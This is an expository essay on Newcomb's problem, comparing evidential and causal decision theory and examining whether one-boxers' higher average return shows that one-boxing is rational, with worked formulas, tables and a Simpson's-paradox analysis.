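# Ranking decision theories by average return when choices are predicted

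## Newcomb's problem and the two standard ways of choosing

A decision theory is a general rule for identifying the rational option in any decision problem, given an agent's aims and beliefs. In most problems, the payoffs do not depend on what anyone expects the agent to do. In some, a predictor, which may be a person, machine or other process, forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast. Followers of one decision theory may then end up richer on average than followers of another, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether this counts in favour of the richer group's theory.

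The argument grew out of Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in print in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except which forecast the predictor made.

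Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original version. The agent still knows that one of them holds the $1,000. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random, so the agent can't get around the prediction by flipping a coin.

The argument for taking one box is that the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the choice, so an agent who takes one box will almost certainly get $1 million, while an agent who takes both will almost certainly get only $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the money is already either in the opaque box or not, and in either case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both.

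People disagree about which of these is obviously right. In 1974 Gardner gave over his *Scientific American* column, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick, who had gone through the first 148 letters from readers trying to solve the puzzle. Of these, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and 22 recommended cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible. Professional philosophers lean the other way. Spencer's review of a 2018 collection of essays on the problem cites a survey published in 2014 in which about 55% of respondents took a stand. Of those, about 40% chose one box and 60% chose both.

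### Options, states and policies

An option is something the agent can do in the situation at hand. A state is a complete way things may be that the present choice cannot influence. Newcomb's problem has two options and, for practical purposes, two states, since the only thing that matters and lies beyond the agent's reach is whether the opaque box is full. An option and a state together fix an outcome:

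| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is $1,000 better in each column. Decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

Schmidtz and Wright also give a second table, whose columns are "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates. The figures are right, but the columns are not states in the sense just given, because the agent's choice influences which column is actual. If the million is already in the box, for example, taking one box makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it mistaken.

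Dominance reasoning goes wrong when the choice can influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and who therefore does not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying would make it more likely. Both camps in the Newcomb dispute agree that he is mistaken, but they disagree about when dominance reasoning is sound. Causal theorists accept it when the choice has no influence on the state. Evidential theorists also require that the choice carry no information about the state, and in Newcomb's problem it carries a great deal.

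A decision policy is a plan that fixes what the agent does in each situation it may meet in a given problem. In the standard problem the agent meets only one situation, two boxes with the contents of one unknown, so a policy amounts to an option. Policies and options differ when the agent can learn something before choosing. If both boxes are transparent, there are two situations (full and empty) and four policies. One policy is to take one box on seeing the million and both on seeing none. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, observes that the predictor will be right about an agent with this policy whatever it forecasts, because the forecast determines whether the box holds the million and the agent then acts as forecast. The predictor will always be wrong about an agent with the reverse policy.

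### The two formulas

Both standard theories tell an agent to weigh the possible payoffs of an option by their probabilities and take the option with the highest total. They differ over which probabilities to use. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, writes the two quantities over the same set of states, which makes the difference easy to see:

Evidential expected value: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · u(A, K)

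Causal expected value: U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Here A is an option, K is a state, and Σ means adding up the products for all the states. The utility u(A, K) is a number for how much the agent values the outcome that A would produce in K. When money is at stake, the usual simplification is to let utility equal dollars. P stands for the agent's degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(K) is the agent's probability for K without assuming any particular choice, while P(K | A) is the probability of K assuming the agent chooses A.

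Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the option with the highest V. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges each option by what it would bring about, holding fixed what the choice cannot affect. In the formulation David Lewis published in 1981, this means choosing the option with the highest U. CDT has several formulations, but they all lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

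Causal theorists leave out the conditioning on A because a choice can be evidence of something without causing it. In Nozick's example in the 1974 column, a man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also inclines people toward scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man somewhat prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's career cannot change who his father was.

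The example is weak because the man should already be able to learn about as much about his genes from his liking for academic life as from the choice itself. If so, even the evidential formula leaves him free to study. Nozick himself warned in the column that a hard case can't be settled just by finding a similar one with a clear answer, because the difference that makes one hard and the other clear may also justify a different decision.

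### A predictor with 90% accuracy

In the standard calculation, a predictor's accuracy is the probability that it forecast the agent's choice, given that choice. For a 90% accurate predictor, the probability that it forecast one-boxing given that the agent one-boxes is 0.9, and so is the probability that it forecast two-boxing given that the agent two-boxes.

That is a stronger condition than being right 90% of the time overall. Neal traces this distinction to the philosopher Isaac Levi, as do Schmidtz and Wright. Imagine 100 agents, 90 of whom take both boxes, and a predictor that always predicts two-boxing. It is right 90% of the time, but it never fills the opaque box, so the ten one-boxers get nothing and the two-boxers get $1,000 each. The usual claim that one-boxers do better depends on the predictor being accurate about each group separately.

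With accuracy in that stronger sense at 90%, the evidential formula gives:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore takes one box, by a margin of $799,000. For the causal formula, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

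Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so a causal chooser does not need to know p to decide.

The value of p still helps explain how the two theories get such different results from the same beliefs. An agent who is nearly sure that she will one-box should be about 90% confident that the box is full, so under CDT she compares $900,000 for one box with $901,000 for both. An agent who is nearly sure that she will two-box should be about 10% confident, so she compares $100,000 with $101,000. Under EDT, an agent compares the $900,000 from the first pair with the $101,000 from the second. Evidential theorists consider this the right comparison because those are the sums an agent should expect on learning which choice she had made. Causal theorists object that the two sums belong to different states of the world, and that no agent ever gets to choose between them.

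### How accurate the predictor has to be

The theories conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, though stories about Newcomb's problem tend to feature a nearly infallible one. If the predictor's accuracy is R, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of $1,000,000 × R, and two-boxing has $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − R). One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R is greater than 0.5005.

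| Accuracy | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is this low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. In general, with a small prize s and a large prize L, EDT takes one box when R is greater than ½ + s/(2L). If the large prize is ten times the small one, the threshold rises to 55%. The threshold also changes for people who value a second half-million less than the first. Nozick noted in Gardner's column that the .5005 figure holds only if utility increases linearly with money.

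Lewis (1979) called the predictor's extreme reliability "inessential" and held that the two conceptions of rationality conflict even when the agent rates that reliability as quite poor. Nozick had presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor had only a 0.6 probability of being right. Neal, who defends two-boxing, thinks Nozick was mistaken and that many people would still take one. Both claims are guesses about psychology, but EDT's formula clearly favours one box at 60%, by $199,000.

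The problem is also more realistic if the predictor is only modestly accurate, because such a predictor would not need superhuman intelligence. Neal describes one that sorts people into categories by their history and a physical examination, then predicts each person's choice from how others in that category have chosen before.

### Accurate in belief and accurate in fact

In the calculation above, 0.9 was a degree of belief. Wells describes a predictor "believed to be 90% reliable", so the expected return of $900,000 depends on what the agent believes. An average return is the mean payoff, over many repetitions of the problem, of those who choose in a certain way, and it depends on how often the predictor is actually correct. Many one-boxers argue from the greater average wealth of one-boxers, so it matters whether they have established a higher average return or only a higher expected return.

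The return an agent expects can differ widely from the average return it gets. Suppose an agent is convinced that the predictor is 90% accurate, but the predictor secretly makes its predictions by tossing a fair coin. EDT still advises this agent to take one box, but over many repetitions one-boxers will average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that Nozick's original statement of the puzzle doesn't determine the actual payouts. Nozick asks the reader to imagine having "enormous confidence" in the predictor and a history that leads one to believe it will be right, but this describes only a state of mind. Greene proposes what he calls an idealized experimental resolution. One first describes the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, then stipulates a situation in which those beliefs match the objective chances,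 and works out the average payoffs there. For Newcomb's problem, one stipulates that the predictor has a high chance of forecasting correctly whether the agent takes one box or two. One-boxers then tend to get the million, and two-boxers the thousand.

Wells remarks that nobody needs to test by experiment whether one-boxers end up richer, since anyone justified in accepting the description of the problem is justified in accepting that they do. This is true of Wells's own description, in which the predictor really is highly reliable. It is true of Nozick's wording only after a step like Greene's. In both cases, the greater wealth of one-boxers follows from the set-up and holds for the imagined population it describes.

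Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses separate symbols for the mean payoff among the people in a population who in fact choose a given option and for an individual agent's model of that mean. Evidential choosers act on their model, while a comparison of riches uses the population mean. To equate the two, Sjölander has to assume explicitly that the relevant models are correct.

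A predictor's overall accuracy, even if correctly measured, may be the wrong probability for a particular agent to use. Neal discusses a vignette by other philosophers in which a forecaster named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. One contestant is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. The student knows that philosophy graduate students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that her opaque box is empty, and taking one box would give her no reason to think otherwise. Cassandra is still right about 99% of all contestants, but for this contestant the probability of a full box given one-boxing is close to zero, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing the agent knows about herself should change her probability that the forecast is correct, given either choice. This condition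 is more plausible at 99.99% accuracy than at 90%, where an agent with an unusual background has more reason to suspect that she is among the 10% of people the predictor gets wrong.

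## The argument from average return

The average-return argument is that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer on average. Philosophers usually call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after a taunt aimed at two-boxers that Lewis, a two-boxer himself, described in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). One-boxers think that two-boxers must have reasoned badly, since they have only thousands while one-boxers have millions.

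### The steps

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, gave the argument in a compact form. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats it almost word for word. In paraphrase:

1. The average return to one-boxing in Newcomb problems is higher than the average return to two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
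4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price add that if everyone knows a strategy will do better on average, playing it is rational, even if CDT implies otherwise.

Step 1 is true if the predictor is accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers separately. But its averages combine people whose opaque box was full with people whose opaque box was empty. Among people who faced the same contents, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

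Step 2 excludes differences in return that come from luck. A lottery winner ends up richer than people who didn't buy a ticket, but she couldn't have known she would win, and buying the ticket may still have been foolish. In Newcomb's problem, everyone can tell in advance which group will be richer. Lewis grants this, saying that two-boxers knew what to expect.

The first problem is in step 3, which moves from a claim about people who take one box to a claim about the option of taking one box. "One-boxing foreseeably does better" may mean only that people who one-box will foreseeably be richer, which causal theorists accept. It may also mean that a given agent would be richer if she took one box than if she took two. Causal theorists deny this, since taking one box would leave her $1,000 poorer. The phrase "anyone who faces the problem" makes step 4 sound damaging because it suggests that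 each two-boxer would have gained by switching, but the averages do not establish that.

Lewis traces the disagreement to two kinds of "if" sentence. One-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand", though both sentences can be true of the same person.

Adam Bales gave a version with figures in 2018. It reaches a verdict on the act first and on the theory afterwards. His predictor is 99% accurate, so one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers, by his calculation, $10,990. One-boxers therefore end up far richer, and the agent knows this before she decides. The argument concludes that it is irrational for her to take both boxes. CDT tells her to take both, so CDT gives flawed guidance. (The two-boxers' figure should be $11,000, as in the earlier table, but nothing turns on the $10.)

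None of these premises mentions rationality, but the conclusion does. A defender of the argument has to say what connects them.

### Two ways to connect riches and rationality

The argument could link average return to rationality through the principle that an option is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. On this principle, one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem because it maximises expected return. Wells objects that an option's expected return is just its evidential expected value. The principle therefore restates evidential decision theory, and a causal theorist has no reason to accept it.

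One-boxers sometimes argue from average return. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, describes the most popular argument for one-boxing as the argument that it maximises expected return, and then supports it with what one-boxers make on average per trial. These averages add no further support if the principle about expected return is already accepted, although they seem to provide a track record from outside the theory.

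Wells thinks the argument is better framed as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT's advice in Newcomb's problem are richer, on average, than people who follow CDT's advice, and the proposed explanation is that EDT's advice is rational and CDT's is not. This version of the argument does not assume EDT at the outset, but its explanation has to compete with others, and causal theorists had offered one before Wells framed the argument this way.

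### The opportunity defence

Causal theorists say that two-boxers are poorer because they were offered less, not because they chose badly. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published this explanation in 1978, Lewis endorsed it in 1981, and James Joyce endorsed it in his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. Ahmed calls it the opportunity defence.

Gibbard and Harper conclude that if a very good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, "then irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis prefers to say "pre-rewarded", so that nobody thinks the irrational choice causes the reward. He writes of two-boxers that "we never were given any choice about whether to have a million".

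Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's work, compares the options each person had. A one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, and so chose the smaller sum available. A two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have got nothing by taking one box, and so chose the larger.

Causal theorists generally agree, Weirich (2015) reports in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, that someone who foresees the problem should turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction, if she can. So they can accept that the wealth of one-boxers shows what sort of person it pays to be when the prediction is made, but they deny that it shows what to choose afterwards. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer comes to hold that the long-run sign of rationality is wealth creation, not wealth.

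Lewis did not expect the defence to persuade a one-boxer. He asked whether both camps could accept its moral, that a good enough predictor can ensure that irrational people get rich and rational people do not. He concluded, with regret, that a one-boxer can consistently reject it. If an agent is confident that exactly one of her options comes with a million, that option is rational by EDT's standard. A predictor can therefore enrich people who are irrational by that standard only by surprising them.

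Lewis proves this by having the predictor change sides. The predictor now announces that it will leave a million just when it expects the agent to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational, and the agent believes it. If EDT counts neither choice as irrational, it leaves nothing. Write P(M | one) for the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and P(M | both) for her probability that it is there if she takes both. The thousand is worth 0.001 of the million, so EDT favours one box when P(M | one) is greater than P(M | both) + 0.001. There are three cases:

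- If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards one-boxers. P(M | one) is then close to 1 and P(M | both) close to 0, which makes one-boxing rational.
- If two-boxing is the irrational choice, the probabilities are the other way round, which makes two-boxing rational.
- If the options tie, there is never a million. Two-boxing is then ahead by $1,000, so they do not tie.

Each case contradicts itself, so nobody could face such a problem. Lewis also answers the objection that an agent might be certain she will do whatever EDT counts as rational, infer that there is no million for her, and take both boxes to get the thousand. Her probability of one-boxing would then be zero, so P(M | one) would be undefined and the proof would fail. Lewis replies that someone who is already certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

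He called the result a standoff. A two-boxer can go into Newcomb's problem expecting to leave poorer than the one-boxers, while a one-boxer can't expect the reverse. This asymmetry isn't independent support for EDT, because it follows directly from the fact that EDT ranks options by the payoffs they lead the agent to expect, and the two camps disagree about whether to rank them that way.

### Blue eyes

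Wells tries to resolve the standoff with a case in which the average-return argument clearly fails. Bluecomb keeps the boxes and sums of Newcomb's problem but replaces the predictor with a highly reliable observer, who looked at the agent yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes.

Two agents, Blue and Green, face Bluecomb once a month for many months. Wells stipulates that each always believes the decision is a one-off and remembers nothing of earlier rounds. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Apart from rare misjudgements by the observer, Blue makes $1,000,000 a month and Green makes $1,000. Blue would still have made $1,000 more each month by taking both boxes, while Green could not have done better by choosing differently.

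Suppose people who one-box in Bluecomb tend to have blue eyes. Wells invents an "insane theory" that advises one-boxing there and a "sane theory" that advises two-boxing. Followers of the insane theory are richer on average, but nobody would infer that its advice is rational. They are richer because most of them have blue eyes, and the observer gives blue-eyed people a chance at the million.

Wells then returns to Newcomb's problem and supposes that the predictor predicts one-boxing if and only if a brain scan shows a certain neural property, E. People who follow EDT tend to have E, and people with E usually find a million in the box. Wells concludes that E explains one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's, and that the average-return argument fails in both problems.

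Having E is like having blue eyes in that the money is in place before the agent chooses, and her choice cannot affect it. But an agent in Bluecomb knows the colour of her eyes, while an agent in Newcomb's problem does not know whether she has E. Wells points out that this is why EDT, unlike the insane theory, recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. Green knows her eyes are green, so taking one box would give her no reason to expect a million.

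An evidentialist can use this difference to restrict the argument from average return to agents who can't tell which of the two groups they belong to. Green can tell, because she knows her eye colour. If she didn't know it and couldn't infer it from anything else she knew about herself, taking one box would be evidence that her eyes were blue. EDT would then recommend one-boxing and CDT two-boxing, as in the original dispute.

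The restriction saves the one-boxer's advice, but not the inference to the best explanation. Even if Green did not know her eye colour, the observer would still have left her box empty because her eyes are green, so the explanation of her poverty would not change. An evidentialist who restricts the argument in this way is no longer explaining the gap in wealth but telling the agent which averages to go by, and that instruction is close to EDT itself.

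E may also be more closely tied to choosing than eye colour is. If E is part of what makes people one-box, the predictor is in effect paying people for how they are disposed to choose, and one-boxers are rich because of their disposition. This supports acquiring the disposition before the scan, which causal theorists already recommend to anyone who can. It supports the act of one-boxing after the scan only with the further claim that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition it was rational to acquire, and the average-return argument does not establish that claim.

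### Ahmed's defence of the argument

Arif Ahmed endorses the average-return argument in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Weirich's review and Schwarz's post discuss his case. Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is better given the agent's situation, but he thinks this is "beside the point". In his view, causal theorists simply have an intuition that it matters how things would be if one acted otherwise, and they keep it despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who attend to such things consistently do worse.

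Schwarz answers that practical rationality is about making the best of one's situation. He notes that Ahmed's evidence comes from imaginary repetitions of Newcomb's problem, in which people who attend to how things would be if they were to act otherwise get a worse choice. When both kinds of people get the same choice, the causal theorist always leaves with $1,000 more. Evidentialists can be described in equally unfriendly terms, as people who give up a guaranteed $1,000 because of a mere intuition that it matters how things will be if one does act otherwise.

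Schwarz also offers two analogies. In the first, people who fly first class are rich and most people in economy are comparatively poor, but this is no reason to buy a first-class ticket. In the second, a host offers a five-star menu to guests who have endorsed CDT, and rotten rat meat or stale bread to guests who have endorsed EDT. The CDT guests eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT.

An evidentialist can reply to both analogies. A passenger usually knows her bank balance, as Green knows her eye colour, so the ticket would tell her nothing new about her wealth. The host rewards people for the theory they have endorsed, while Newcomb's predictor goes by what they will choose and would reward one-boxers equally whether or not they had heard of EDT. Still, the analogies show that a difference in average wealth is not enough for the argument, so its defenders have to say which differences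 count.

Ahmed counts an outcome as foreseeable if the agent can foresee it from the information she has when she chooses. He uses this definition to set aside two apparent counterexamples, a Newcomb problem with transparent boxes and a betting case from Frank Arntzenius. Schwarz accepts that EDT never does foreseeably worse in this sense, but asks why anyone should judge a decision rule by that standard. Ahmed works out what is foreseeable from the agent's probabilities conditional on each option, so judging a rule by his standard amounts to asking whether it agrees with EDT.

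Ahmed has a matching complaint. He grants that two-boxers do better in repetitions that hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, but says causal theorists can't justify singling out those repetitions without assuming their own view. Schwarz agrees, but says the same is true of the repetitions Ahmed prefers, and concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

Ahmed might still appeal to how foolish two-boxing looks when it keeps turning out badly. Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* makes it look very foolish. Professor Causey keeps sticking his finger into what look like electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it shocks them if they touch it and gives them a slightly worse shock, at a distance, if they don't. If it predicts no touch, it never shocks them, and it plays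 a pleasant melody if they touch it. Touching is better in both cases, so Causey touches the outlets and keeps getting shocked, while freshmen who have not yet taken his course walk past unharmed.

Elga lists replies a causal theorist could make, including that only outcomes with shocks were available to people like Causey and that readers may be reacting to the outlets as though they were ordinary. He also gives the other side's answer, which is that touching an ordinary outlet is silly because people who touch it usually get shocked and people who don't touch it usually avoid a shock, and that the same is true of Causey's outlets.

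The play then turns to Professor Evidentia, who follows EDT and wants to spare her visitor pain. She prepares to fire a stun gun at the visitor. A week earlier, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the visitor twenty shocks. Firing is therefore evidence that the visitor was spared those shocks. The visitor remembers whether she got them, but when she tries to say so, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because if she knew, she would see no point in firing.

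Elga thinks that Causey and Evidentia face problems with the same structure, so a theory that approves of one professor condemns the other. Many readers will find both of them irrational. If Elga is right, those readers are reacting to irrelevant details in at least one of the cases. The sense that Causey must be doing something wrong because he is the one who keeps getting hurt is then weak evidence against CDT.

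### Frankfurt cases

Ahmed later attacked the opportunity defence directly by asking whether two-boxers lacked an opportunity to win the million. His argument uses a type of example from the debate about free will. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used such an example to challenge the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something and will force him to if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to do it, so Black never steps in. Frankfurt held that Jones had no alternative but was still responsible.

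In later versions, Black gets an earlier warning. Jones is voting in the 2008 US presidential election, and Black, who supports Obama, has put a chip in his brain. The chip watches for a neural pattern that always comes before a decision to vote for McCain. If it appears, Black makes Jones choose and vote for Obama. It never appears, and Jones votes for Obama as he had always intended. Ahmed takes from this case only the claim that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain. He then alters it in stages:

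- The chip watches, but Black can't interfere. Jones now has an opportunity to vote for McCain.
- Black can interfere with the voting machine, but not with Jones. If the pattern appears, he makes both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can press the McCain button, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.
- The machine pays out money. The Obama button pays $1,000 and the McCain button pays nothing. If the pattern appears, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. The pattern does not appear, and he presses the Obama button and gets $1,000.

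The final version is a Newcomb problem, in which pressing the McCain button corresponds to one-boxing. The pattern comes about seven seconds before the choice, so the choice cannot affect it, and the Obama button pays $1,000 more whether or not the pattern has appeared. But everyone who presses the McCain button gets the million, so EDT recommends pressing it as long as Jones thinks the pattern appears in fewer than 99.9% of people who press the Obama button.

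Nothing outside Jones stopped him from pressing the McCain button, so he had an opportunity to press it. Black had also arranged things so that nobody presses it without getting the million. If that sort of arrangement removed Jones's opportunity to vote for McCain in the original case, here it removed his opportunity to press the button without getting the million. Since Jones could press the button, and could not press it without getting the million, Ahmed concludes that he could get the million and so can't plead that he never had the chance.

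One objection is that Jones could not have pressed the McCain button just then, because his brain had not shown the pattern. Ahmed replies that a person's own brain state is not an outside obstacle, and that Jones could have waited and pressed it later. He also describes a looser version in which the pattern nearly always comes first. Pressing the button and missing the million is then possible but very unlikely. Ahmed compares Jones to a man locked in a room by a combination lock with 100 million settings. The man might find the right one, but nobody would say he has an opportunity to leave.

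A causal theorist has a better objection about the meaning of "opportunity". Suppose Jones has an opportunity to get something only if he would have got it by choosing differently, with everything his choice does not cause held fixed. The chip had detected nothing when he chose, so he would have got nothing by pressing the McCain button. He therefore had no opportunity to win the million. Ahmed accepts this, but points out that in the same sense Jones did have an opportunity to vote for McCain in the original case. Black was not interfering, so if Jones had chosen McCain, he would have voted for McCain.

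Ahmed therefore claims only that if Jones lacked the opportunity to vote for McCain, the opportunity defence fails in the money version. Many causal theorists can deny without much difficulty that Jones lacked this opportunity, since they already understand opportunities in terms of what would have happened. Denying it is harder for anyone who also relies on cases with an early warning to show that people can be responsible without alternatives.

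Ahmed also doubts that lacking an opportunity in the causal theorist's sense excuses anyone. In Frankfurt's first example, Black waits until Jones has decided, so Jones would not have acted otherwise even if he had chosen to, yet he still seems responsible. Ahmed also uses William MacAskill's moral version of Newcomb's problem, in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. He thinks it reasonable to blame a two-boxer for betting with other people's lives. A causal theorist will answer that the wish was either in the box or not before the agent chose, so the example repeats the original dispute with higher stakes.

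### Why Bales finds a deadlock

Bales has defended CDT elsewhere, but he does not think the average-return argument settles the dispute in favour of either side. He begins with a case that has no predictor. Half the people in a group have black hair and half have blonde hair, and each person chooses between a button labelled "black" and a button labelled "blonde". A black-haired person receives $1,000,000 for pressing "black", and a blonde-haired person receives $100 for pressing "blonde". Pressing the button that doesn't match one's hair pays nothing. If 99% of each half press the matching button, people who press "black" average $990,000 and people who press "blonde" average $99. The blonde-haired people who pressed "blonde" still chose correctly, because the other button would have paid them nothing.

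Bales concludes from this that differences in return reflect the rationality of people's choices only if their circumstances are the same except for the choice itself and whatever it makes a difference to. The comparison of the two buttons is unfair because the groups also differ in hair colour, and pressing a button makes no difference to that.

Applying the condition to Newcomb's problem requires a view about what counts as making a difference. On a causal view, the choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box. One-boxers and two-boxers typically face different contents, so comparing their average wealth is unfair and the argument fails. On an evidential view, a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, including what is in the box. The contents may then differ between the groups without making the comparison unfair, so the argument can proceed. Bales concludes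 that the argument undermines CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal view, and that rejecting that view in effect means rejecting CDT.

He finds the same fault in a simple argument for CDT. People often advise a friend against doing something because it won't make a difference. If making a difference means causing something, this advice supports CDT. But an evidentialist can accept the advice while denying that making a difference means causing something.

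Wells draws the stronger conclusion that the average-return argument in Newcomb's problem is unsound. He counts a comparison of returns only if the agents' circumstances are equal on average, where an agent's circumstances are the facts about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. This is Bales's condition with the causal view built in, so an evidentialist who rejects that view can reject the condition too.

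In 2016, Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden thought they had found a problem in which the deadlock does not arise. Houdini, a perfect predictor, fills three crates according to which one he expects the agent to choose. People who choose crate A get a million, and people who choose crate C get nothing. Hare and Hedden argue that a self-aware follower of CDT will end up choosing C. She rules out choosing A because crate B never pays less than A and pays more if Houdini predicted A. Since Houdini predicts perfectly, she can then also rule out that he predicted A. Once she has done so, crate C has the same kind of advantage over B.

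The causal comparison, which holds the contents fixed, favours two-boxing in Newcomb's problem but does not favour C in Houdini's problem. All three crates are empty for the people who choose C, so any choice would have paid them nothing. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate here, since C does worse on the evidential comparison and only ties on the causal one. Bales replies that their argument requires C to do worse than A, which it does not on the causal comparison, so they too must first reject that comparison. He suspects that the difficulty is general, and that making a difference is so central to practical rationality that no argument could decide between the two theories while staying neutral about what making a difference means.

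## Which repetitions enter the average

Bales's deadlock concerns which agents it is fair to compare, and the same question arises within any single average. Every average return covers a set of instances, each a single occasion on which an agent faces a decision problem, with the problem's state and the agent's information settled. Whoever computes the average has to choose which instances to include and how to weight them. This choice is the average's instance selection, and few people who argue from averages state it. Changing it can reverse the ranking of one-boxers and two-boxers without changing any payoff.

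### Two hundred agents

Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor is 90% accurate about each group. It fills the opaque box for 90 of the one-boxers and 10 of the two-boxers.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full box | 90 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Empty box | 10 people, $0 each | 90 people, $1,000 each | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
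| Everyone | $900,000 on average | $101,000 on average | One-boxers, by $799,000 |

Two-boxers average more than one-boxers among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. Overall, they average $799,000 less, because most one-boxers have a full box and most two-boxers have an empty one.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association found in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 data, in which the share of patients who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. This can happen because an overall rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and the two countries could have had very different proportions of old and young patients.

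Such a reversal can happen only if the groups are spread differently over the subgroups, as one-boxers and two-boxers are over full and empty boxes. The subgroup results must also overlap, so that some members of the group that trails in every subgroup still do better than some members of the other group. For example, one-boxers with a full box get $1,000,000, while two-boxers with an empty one get $1,000. If the transparent box held more than the opaque box ever could, two-boxers would lead overall however good the predictor was.

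The paradox leaves open which comparison to act on. The encyclopedia begins with a trial of 52 patients in which treated and untreated patients recovered equally often overall, but treated patients recovered more often among men and also among women. A doctor who knew a patient's sex would presumably give the treatment, and it would be odd to withhold it just because she didn't know. A natural solution is to go by the subgroups, since the treatment can't change anyone's sex. Causal theorists reason the same way about the contents of the opaque box. An evidentialist can accept the medical verdict and still one-box, because a doctor's decision to treat is normally no evidence of the patient's sex, while an agent's decision to one-box is strong evidence that the box is full.

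### The gap formula

A short formula covers every version of this comparison. Let a be the share of one-boxers who face a full box, and b the share of two-boxers who do. One-boxers average 1,000,000a dollars. Two-boxers average 1,000,000b + 1,000, because all of them also get the thousand. One-boxing therefore leads by

1,000,000(a − b) − 1,000 dollars.

One-boxers are ahead when a exceeds b by more than 0.001. The sizes of the two groups make no difference.

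| Predictor | a | b | One-boxers' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | $999,000 |
| 90% accurate about each group | 0.9 | 0.1 | $799,000 |
| 50.05% accurate about each group | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −$1,000 |
| Always forecasts two-boxing | 0 | 0 | −$1,000 |

In Ahmed's voting-machine case, where a is 1, the formula gives back the 99.9% threshold.

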